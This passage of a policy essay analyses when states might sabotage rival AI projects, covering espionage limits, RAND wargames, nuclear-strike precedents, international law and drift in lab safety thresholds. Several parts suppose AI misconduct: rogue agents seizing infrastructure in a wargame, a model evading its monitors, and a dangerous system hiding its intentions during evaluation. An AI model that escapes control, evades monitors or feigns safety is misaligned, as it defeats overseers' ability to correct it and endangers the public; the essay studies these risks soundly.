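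Arnold gives three reasons, besides the unreliability of chip counts, to expect states to monitor each other's projects poorly. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report. Development is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. And spying can cause a crisis, since agents sent to check how close a rival is to superintelligence could also steal what they find. A state that feared sabotage might also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced, which would lead to more missed alarms.

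Watching more laboratories makes a false alarm much more likely. If B watched twelve independent projects, all at a harmless level of 70, and set its trigger at 76, it would have a 56 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. The real figure might be lower, because errors about similar projects tend to go in the same direction.

China may see more than Arnold's argument suggests. Delaney expects China to follow American work closely and doubts that American companies are secure enough to prevent this. Arnold agrees that Western laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, so China would probably learn more about American projects than the United States would about China's. But Chinese officials who share some experts' doubts about large language models could read accurate reports from an American laboratory without being alarmed.

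### A hair trigger or a useful ambiguity

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, fear that uncertainty about the moment of danger would make both sides quicker to attack. Each would watch the other's AI development with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. They warn that this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this might happen. A state that thinks it is close to superintelligence expects its rival to attack for that reason, so it considers attacking first, and the rival can reason the same way.

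Mazarr has since argued that there is no obvious point at which to launch an attack, because superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. Mazarr finds this reassuring, since no single step would give one country absolute dominance. It is less reassuring for a state that fears losing control, because B can be alarmed without seeing a sudden jump, and a gradually growing danger gives it many occasions to wonder whether it has already waited too long. CNAS likewise warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable, and recommends that Washington track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds.

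Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of acting on poor intelligence, with or without their proposal. They argue that red lines can be vague, since laws full of terms such as "reasonable" still constrain behavior, while tax law, which tries to be exact, is unusually fragile. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. Under their proposal, states would start with a rough red line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, early, limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

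The comparison with law overlooks that people tolerate a vague word like "reasonable" because a court will eventually make a binding decision about what it means. A and B have no such court, so each would interpret a vague red line using its own estimate of the danger threshold. Talks could fix this if A merely misunderstood where B would act. Sabotage would communicate B's red line much less reliably, because A already suspects that B's fear is a pretext and may take the damage as proof.

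A vague trigger might still restrain A better than a precise one. If B announced a trigger at 76, A could run a system at 75.9 without provoking an attack. If A knows only that B will act somewhere between 72 and 80, it has to allow for an attack throughout that range. But because A doesn't know exactly where the trigger is, it is also more likely to cross it by accident.

### Leaders' beliefs and the decision to attack

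Arguments about red lines assume that a state attacks because of what it observes. Research on preventive war suggests that what its leaders already believe matters at least as much. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework for judging when AGI might lead to such a war and applied it to three scenarios. RAND's revised version is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in a newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025):

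- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a state expects
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the state thinks that conflict with its rival, or extreme demands from it, is inevitable

In the example of A and B, the second variable is the 60 percent of the risk that sabotage removes, and the third is the 15 units that B loses by carrying it out. The other two variables concern power and hostility, so B's fear of a loss of control would be a further motive that the framework doesn't list.

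Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall, but they think the risk of an attack is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

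Clark concludes from this that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack a rival's project, even though telling them seems obviously right. Warnings about loss of control may persuade a leader to stop a dangerous project at home, but they also give that leader a reason to sabotage one abroad.

According to Mazarr, neither government seemed to expect a sudden and decisive shift. American officials assumed the United States was ahead and would stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr thought a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change these expectations. A November 2026 article in *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion" might be an early sign of such a change in Beijing, if leaders there share its view.

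### Attacks on nuclear programs

The closest historical record concerns nuclear facilities. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including abandoned plans is important because a list of actual attacks would leave out governments that were badly frightened but held back.

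Allied forces raided heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980 and Israel destroyed it in 1981, while Iraq repeatedly struck Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr later in the decade. Some of the most relevant cases ended without an attack. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and Soviet leaders considered doing so in 1969.

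Fuhrmann and Kreps compared these cases statistically with pairs of states in which nobody planned an attack. A state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it if it had already fought the other state, if their foreign policy interests diverged widely, or if the other state was highly autocratic. None of these factors measures how close the rival was to a bomb. The United States did not plan to bomb British or French reactors, although both countries were building nuclear weapons.

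If the pattern holds for AI, the same test result could lead a state to attack an enemy's project but only question an ally about its own. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their interests diverge widely today. Only China is highly autocratic, so these three factors would make an American attack on a Chinese project somewhat more likely than the reverse. But most of the states that were attacked had no nuclear weapons, and when Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, a war was already under way. The statistics are therefore a poor guide to how either superpower would behave toward a nuclear-armed rival.

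Osirak also shows that a state may decide when to attack based on when its opportunity will end. Israeli leaders wanted to bomb the reactor before it began operating, though Iraq was still years from a bomb, because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A state that feared a rival's AI project might likewise act just before the project moved to a better protected site, while the system was still well below the level that state considered dangerous.

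### An attack nobody could attribute

An accident might also be a trigger, since visible harm from an AI system seems harder to dispute than a test score. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that tests this. RAND ran it four times over two months from the spring of 2025, with groups of 11 to 14 people. Of the 50 places in all, current or former senior officials filled 7, government staff 10, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere 33.

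The players acted as senior American national security officials advising the president. In the first of two rounds, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and the players did not know who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

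In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw they could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also made them favor more aggressive responses.

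The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a faster way to trace AI agents to their owners, a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency.

The exercise is limited evidence because all the players represented one country, RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and the players were responding to an attack rather than deciding whether to prevent one. But it suggests that even a deadly accident could be an unclear trigger, and differing threshold estimates would make it less clear.

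Suppose a similar attack occurs while A is running its system at level 78, and the evidence fits a loss of control and a deliberate attack by another state equally well. Both A and B had put the chance of a deliberate attack at 5 percent. A had put the risk of losing control at 1.4 percent, so it now sees only a 22 percent chance that its own system is responsible, and it starts looking for an enemy. B had put that risk at 34.5 percent and is now 87 percent sure that A's system has escaped. B would want A to shut the system down at once, just when A is most likely to suspect B of the attack.

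## Checking whether such an attack would be lawful

Before State B attacked State A's AI project, B's government lawyers would have to decide whether the attack was legal. Most international lawyers would call a missile strike illegal, even if the project were as dangerous as B believed, because the right of self-defense applies to attacks and B fears an accident.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

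### Whether sabotage counts as force

Bombing a data center is plainly a use of force, but cyber operations are harder to classify. The best-known guide is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding study that legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia. The experts treated a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. They considered factors such as how severe, immediate and direct the harm was. Some thought Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, even amounted to an armed attack.

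Opinion is divided on whether an attack that does no physical damage is a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states would count purely virtual harm if its effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack. The table applies these views to four things B might do.

| B's operation | Is it a use of force? |
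|---|---|
| Stealing A's model | No, this is espionage |
| Corrupting the training data so that the run fails | Disputed |
| Using malware to burn out chips or cooling equipment | Probably |
| Firing missiles at the data center | Yes |

An operation that falls short of force may still violate A's sovereignty, but A could not lawfully answer it with missiles. If B does use force, A's right to respond with force depends on whether every use of force is an armed attack, which is disputed. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses are. The United States rejects that distinction, and so does *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), a statement of the law from the British institute Chatham House. On the American view, if B's malware burned out A's chips and this counted as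 force, A could use necessary and proportionate force in self-defense. But Wilmshurst limits self-defense to military attacks and treats a computer virus that disables a water supply's controls as economic damage, so on that reading A might have no such right.

Article 51 also requires a state to report its self-defense to the Security Council immediately, which B could not do if it kept its sabotage secret.

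### How close an attack must be

Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces seized and burned the American steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

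Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a broader reading in 2012 for attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. Under the Bethlehem principles, a government also considers how probable an attack is, how much harm it would do, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. It need not know exactly where or how the attackers will strike. Whether there will be another chance would matter most to B, which might be unable to stop A's project once A had moved it to a protected site.

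President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 went further, reserving the right to act against rogue states and terrorists "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". But Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, points out in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the United States never adopted preventive self-defense as its legal position. When it invaded Iraq in 2003, it argued that Iraq had broken the terms of a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

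Wilmshurst finds no legal basis for using force against a threat that has not yet taken shape. Even the broader readings of imminence assume that somebody intends to attack.

### Osirak and Resolution 487

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981, and told the Security Council it had acted in self-defense to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. On June 19 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel.

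The United States voted for the resolution. Finucane quotes the American view that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient reason to use force against it. By that standard, B could not lawfully attack even if it proved that A's system could destroy B.

B's legal case is weaker than Israel's in one way, because Israel feared that Iraq would deliberately use a bomb, while nobody in A's government wants its system to escape. B could reply that the danger it faces is harder to deter, since fear of retaliation might have restrained Iraq's leaders but can't prevent an accident. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but it doesn't make an accident an armed attack.

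### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and other targets on the night of June 12, 2025 (Just Security, *Indefensible*, 2025), and American bombers joined nine days later. According to a statement by legal scholars on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, Israel told the Security Council that Iran had enriched uranium beyond any civilian need, obstructed inspectors and drawn up warhead plans. The scholars found no legitimate claim of self-defense. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers and jurists, argues that the threat was imminent because Israel was entitled to assume that Iran would fire a nuclear warhead as soon as it had one.

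The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. On April 21 the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, defended the American campaign in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the two countries were already in an armed conflict with Iran, so they did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. In a footnote he added that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack by a hostile regime would come before the regime obtained a weapon.

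In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026), Finucane replied that Rubinstein had identified no Iranian attack since June 2025, and that President Trump had himself declared that war over. Finucane also objected that Rubinstein had confused the rules for fighting a war with the rules for starting one. In Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), more than 100 US-based specialists called the February attack a clear violation of the UN Charter.

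Governments were less critical than the lawyers. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen report that Canada and Australia supported the operation, while Germany declined to judge its legality. Spain and Italy said it was illegal, and China and Russia condemned it. Shany and Cohen suggest that governments may be returning to the idea that an attack can be "illegal but legitimate", or to a 19th-century right of self-preservation. They worry that states would abuse such a right, but they also fault the existing system for leaving Israel to face an existential threat alone. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) rejects their suggestion that the law needs to change and calls the attack a war of aggression.

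After new American strikes on southern Iran in June 2026, Tehran invoked the UN Charter's self-defense clause to justify its retaliation, according to Times of Oman's *Tehran cites UN self-defence clause for retaliatory strikes on US* (2026). In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was still arguing that future risks alone do not justify self-defense, as EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) reports.

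China could adapt Rubinstein's footnote to justify an attack on an American project by arguing that its last effective opportunity to stop a superintelligence would come before the United States built it. Rubinstein was writing about nuclear weapons in the hands of a regime that openly threatens other states, but each government would decide for itself which rivals were hostile. China would also have to explain why its strike was lawful when it had condemned the strikes on Iran.

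Iran has already attacked Amazon's data centers, and an analysis listed under Just Security's *Article 51* articles discusses when such buildings are lawful military targets. Even if B went to war lawfully, each data center it bombed would also have to be a lawful target. A center that trained A's model might also run hospital records and banking systems.

### An accident with no attacker

Wilmshurst defines an armed attack as an intentional act, so an accident doesn't qualify, however much harm is feared. A state would have no right of self-defense against a badly run nuclear reactor about to melt down near its border, even if the meltdown might kill more people than an invasion. The same applies to an AI system that might escape its operators.

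B's lawyers might argue that the escaped system would itself be the attacker, like an armed group based on A's territory. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to use force against such a group if the host government is unwilling or unable to stop it. Other states dispute this, and nobody has established that software can commit an armed attack in its own right. The argument would also help B less before an escape than after one. At level 78, B estimates a 34.5 percent chance that the danger threshold lies below A's system, but it can't identify an attacker that has decided to act.

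They might instead try to hold A responsible for using force unintentionally. Buchan examines whether a state can break Article 2(4) by accident, for example if faulty facial recognition leads its drone to kill the wrong person abroad. But in Buchan's cases the state has sent a system to operate inside or against another country, whereas A is running its system at home.

The threat to national survival wouldn't settle whether the attack was lawful either. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defense, when its survival was at stake. The court left open which weapons a state could use in self-defense, but it did not say that a threat to survival creates a right of self-defense where there is no attack.

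B would have a somewhat better case if it said that A intended to use the system to dominate B, because that would at least allege a deliberate attack. B would still have to show that the attack was imminent. The law therefore gives B a reason to present a fear of accidents as a fear of aggression. A already suspects that B's safety warnings are a pretext, and a legal brief that barely mentioned safety would seem to confirm that suspicion.

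### The legal case for attacking AI projects

Few lawyers have written about attacks on AI projects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit argument for a right to attack in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. Its Article XII invokes self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, even if the project belonged to a state that had never joined the treaty.

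Under the draft, a member could use this power only if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the treaty's executive council would review its actions. Other members would promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression.

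The *Caroline* test allows force in self-defense only when an attack is imminent, but Article XII would allow it when AI development is imminent. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. States did attack weapons programs in those cases, but other governments did not generally accept the attacks as lawful.

A treaty also can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't joined it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, UN members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under other treaties. The draft treaty would provide a stronger legal basis for acting against a state that had joined, because that state would have consented in advance, though lawyers disagree about whether it could later withdraw its consent. So the treaty would give B the least legal help if A thought the danger was remote and refused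 to sign.

### Necessity

A state can plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation in an emergency. The plea doesn't require an attacker, so it suits an accident better than self-defense does. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out its modern form in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

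The commission's commentary discusses the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off the English coast, outside British waters, in 1967. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no government protested. But bombing a wreck at sea is very different from bombing a working data center on another state's territory.

The leading judgment on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but it rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The court did say that a distant peril could count as imminent if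 it was certain and inevitable.

B could hardly call a 34.5 percent risk certain. The commission's commentary, however, allows some uncertainty about the future if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril. Even then, B would have trouble showing that sabotage was the only way to avert the peril. Under the commentary, a state can't plead necessity if it has a lawful alternative, even a more expensive one. In the example, B could pay A 16 units to stop, and both would be better off. B would have to show that no such deal was possible, perhaps because A had refused it or because B couldn't trust A to keep it.

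Under Article 26, necessity also never excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't set it aside. The commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. Lawyers disagree about whether every minor use of force falls under the ban, but a missile strike on A's territory almost certainly would. At best, necessity might excuse B for corrupting a training run without damaging any equipment.

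### Countermeasures and the duty to prevent harm

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. B might suspend its obligations under a trade agreement, or interfere with A's computers in a way that does not amount to force. Article 50 of the commission's articles rules out the threat or use of force as a countermeasure. B would also have to show that A had already broken an obligation, and no treaty forbids A from running a system at level 78.

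The most promising candidate is the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted separate articles on preventing such harm, and these explicitly cover low-probability disasters. The articles are not a treaty, but in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change the ICJ confirmed that customary law requires states to prevent significant environmental harm.

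If this duty applies to AI, B can invoke it without persuading A to accept B's estimate of the danger threshold. A's own estimate of 1.4 percent is a low probability of disaster, so A would have to assess the risk, notify B and consult it. If A did all this carefully, it could still go ahead over B's objection. The commission's articles cover only harm through physical consequences, and it is unclear whether this includes a system that spreads through computer networks before it causes physical damage.

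*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from human rights law. It argues that no legitimate aim could justify a loss of control that led to human extinction, so the right to life requires governments to take precautions. The argument could support strict regulation of A's laboratories, but it gives B no right to bomb them.

Only the Security Council could clearly authorize force to prevent an AI accident. It can act against any "threat to the peace", and in 2014 it applied that term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The Council could use this power against smaller states, but the United States and China, the two states most likely to build superintelligence, could each veto a resolution against itself.

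### Whose estimate the law would use

If a court accepted that a sufficiently likely loss of control could justify an attack, it would have to decide whose estimate of the danger to use. If B's honest belief were enough, B could lawfully attack at level 78, and a more frightened state could lawfully attack almost any project. An article in *JUSTICE* quotes a commentator who argues that the state claiming self-defense must initially decide for itself whether self-defense is warranted.

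Wilmshurst agrees that the threatened state decides first, but requires it to act in good faith and on grounds that others can assess. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the test is likewise whether the state's conclusion was reasonable given the information available at the time. The ICJ seemed stricter in the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States, where it called necessity an objective requirement that allows no "measure of discretion". After an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down in 1988, the United States suggested that such an error might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree.

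A test of reasonableness works best when people can agree afterwards on what a careful observer would have seen, such as an airliner on a radar screen. But competent scientists could defend either A's estimate or B's, so a court might find both reasonable. If it averaged the two, it would put the risk at 18 percent. Sabotage would then avert an expected loss of 10.8 but cause a loss of 15, so B should not attack. However, the law has no rule for averaging estimates, or for how high the probability must be to justify an attack.

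Judging the attack by facts that emerged later would favor B if the danger threshold turned out to be 75 and A if it turned out to be 100. But if B destroyed A's system, nobody would learn whether it would have escaped. Wilmshurst considers this a fatal flaw in preventive self-defense, because when a state acts before a threat has materialized, nobody can judge afterwards whether the attack was lawful.

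## Revising the estimates as stronger systems arrive without disaster

AI companies keep releasing more capable systems, and none has yet caused a loss of control. Each safe release is evidence about where the danger threshold lies, and states usually respond by raising their estimates of it. This can be reasonable, but it does not make the next system safer.

### Why the estimate rises

Suppose a state has no idea where the danger threshold lies, so it considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Its central estimate is 50. Engineers then run a system at level 60, and nothing goes wrong. If crossing the threshold would have caused an immediate disaster, the threshold must lie between 60 and 100, and the central estimate rises to 80.

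The state is right to raise its estimate, because it has ruled out every value below 60. But the next ten-point advance is now more likely than the first to cross the threshold. At the outset, each ten-point stretch had a 10 percent chance of containing the threshold. Now only 40 points remain, so the stretch from 60 to 70 has a 25 percent chance of containing it.

| Highest level run safely | Central estimate | Chance that the next ten points contain the threshold |
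|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 percent |
| 20 | 60 | 12.5 percent |
| 40 | 70 | 16.7 percent |
| 60 | 80 | 25 percent |
| 80 | 90 | 50 percent |

A government's systems would get closer to its central estimate of the danger threshold, from 50 points below it at the start to 10 points below it at level 80. A government that watched only the estimate would still feel safer with each release.

A strict risk tolerance doesn't solve the problem if the state recalculates its stopping line after every success. With a tolerance of 5 percent, it would first stop at level 5, then at 9.75, and after 14 steps at about 51. No single step carried more than a 5 percent risk, but at the outset the chance of crossing the threshold on the way to 51 was 51 percent. The state may reasonably continue if each step brings benefits worth a 5 percent risk, but it should have stopped at level 5 if 5 percent was the most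 its citizens would accept in total.

### When a safe record is evidence of low risk

The risk of the next step rises in this example because the state was sure that the threshold lay somewhere below 100. A state with a different starting belief might think that every ten points of progress carry the same 10 percent risk, however many steps have gone well. Its central estimate of the threshold would then always be about 66 points ahead of its best system.

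Or the state might not know how risky each step is. Suppose it thinks a 2 percent risk and an 18 percent risk per ten-point step are equally likely. Six safe steps are much more likely if the risk is 2 percent, so after seeing them the state becomes about 74 percent confident in the lower figure.

| Starting belief | Risk of the first ten points | Risk of the next ten points after 60 safe ones |
|---|---|---|
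| The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 | 10 percent | 25 percent |
| Every ten points carry a 10 percent risk | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Every ten points carry the same unknown risk, either 2 or 18 percent | 10 percent | 6.1 percent |

So three governments could start with the same fear of the next system, watch the same six releases and end up with very different estimates of the danger. The first belief suits someone who expects control to fail once AI passes human ability, since every release brings that point closer, while the last suits someone who doubts that capable systems are especially dangerous.

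Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how people build and govern the technology, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, a safe release shows only that a particular system was safe under particular precautions. A state that ran a level 60 system under constant monitoring has learned little about whether the system would be safe unmonitored.

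Laboratories already cite their past safety as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that the company's newest models are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their aims. The report also acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Past safety is good evidence about a system that closely resembles its predecessors, but much weaker evidence after a large jump.

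### How one safe release can drive two states apart

Suppose State A runs its system at level 78 for a year without harm. If both states think that crossing the danger threshold would have caused a visible disaster within the year, both can rule out a threshold below 78. State B's stopping line rises from 71.8 to 78.4, and A's from 83.6 to 84.7. The disputed zone narrows by about half.

But B may expect the harm to take longer to appear. A system that had escaped correction might wait to act until it controlled more computers, or its operators might not notice the problem for years. If B thinks such a system has a 90 percent chance of still looking harmless after one year, B's estimate of the risk at level 78 falls only from 34.5 to 32.1 percent. B's stopping line stays near 72 while A's still rises, so the disputed zone grows from 11.8 to 12.8 points.

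A spotless year could even raise B's estimate of the risk. Suppose B expects a dangerous system to hide its intentions and a safe one to make clumsy mistakes, so it gives the dangerous system an 80 percent chance of a spotless year and the safe one only 50 percent. A spotless year would then raise B's estimate from 34.5 to about 46 percent. To be consistent, B would then have to lower its estimate to about 17 percent if it saw misbehavior. If B treats both good and bad behavior as proof of danger, it is no longer learning from the system's behavior.

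B's concern about delay has some support from the AI laboratories. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that these results don't establish whether the risk is high or low. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish, so governments will often judge a new system by what they have learned about an older one.

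### Normalization of deviance

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold weather, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damaged seals since 1981. The original design was supposed to keep hot gas from reaching the seals, but each time a shuttle came home safely, NASA and its contractor found reasons to accept the damage.

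The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People depart from their own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Vaughan found that the staff had mostly followed NASA's rules, making a series of small decisions that each seemed reasonable in light of the one before.

NASA mistakenly counted flights with damaged seals only as successes, when they were also near misses. The safe returns were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last launch. If the engineers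 were right, the chance of that record was still 79 percent, so it gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

A laboratory would repeat NASA's mistake if it caught a model evading its monitors, released the model anyway, and came to regard evasion as ordinary because no harm followed. A state can guard against this by writing down in advance which behavior would count as a warning. If it later starts explaining such behavior away, it will have a record of what it used to believe.

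### Whether the laboratories' limits have drifted upward

An early example of caution giving way involved misuse rather than loss of control. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The following year, it offered customers access to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

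Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that links levels of capability to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a revision history, and Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's April 2025 changes to its Preparedness Framework. The two companies' main changes went in several directions.

| Date and company | Change | Direction | Reason given |
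|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Raised | This ability is less dangerous than the company had thought |
| October 2024, Anthropic | New threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Added | Progress could outrun efforts to assess the risks |
| April 2025, OpenAI | "High risk" models allowed with safeguards, where "medium" had been the limit | Raised | Clearer links between capability levels and safeguards |
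| February 2026, Anthropic | No more promise to meet the strictest standards alone | Loosened | Less careful rivals might carry on |
| May 2026, Anthropic | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Redefined | A closer match to the threat |
| July 2026, Anthropic | Automated research counts only if overall progress accelerates | Narrowed | Steady progress need not lead to a runaway |

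Anthropic's October 2024 change to its self-copying trigger is the clearest case of a company deciding that danger begins later than it had thought. Anthropic set the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and later concluded that self-copying at that level did not require stronger safeguards.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026 because it feared that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic therefore changed when it would stop without announcing any change in its estimate of the danger.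 An analyst in Beijing would have been wrong to read the new policy as a sign that American engineers were growing more confident.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than leaving promises in place that a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already tied part of its policy to its competitors. Fortune reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. One company's release could therefore lead another to loosen its limits before anyone knew whether the first release was safe.

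The companies have left at least one threshold within reach, however. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

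Anthropic followed in November, when it said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing of November 10, in which the company based its judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Much of the evidence on acceleration arrives late, and Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. By relying on forecasts, it did not wait for harm. But meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more security work, monitoring and outside review, not to a halt.

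Outside experts had struggled to tell whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the company's confidential data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign government would have to make the same judgment with far less information.

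### The agents that broke out in 2026

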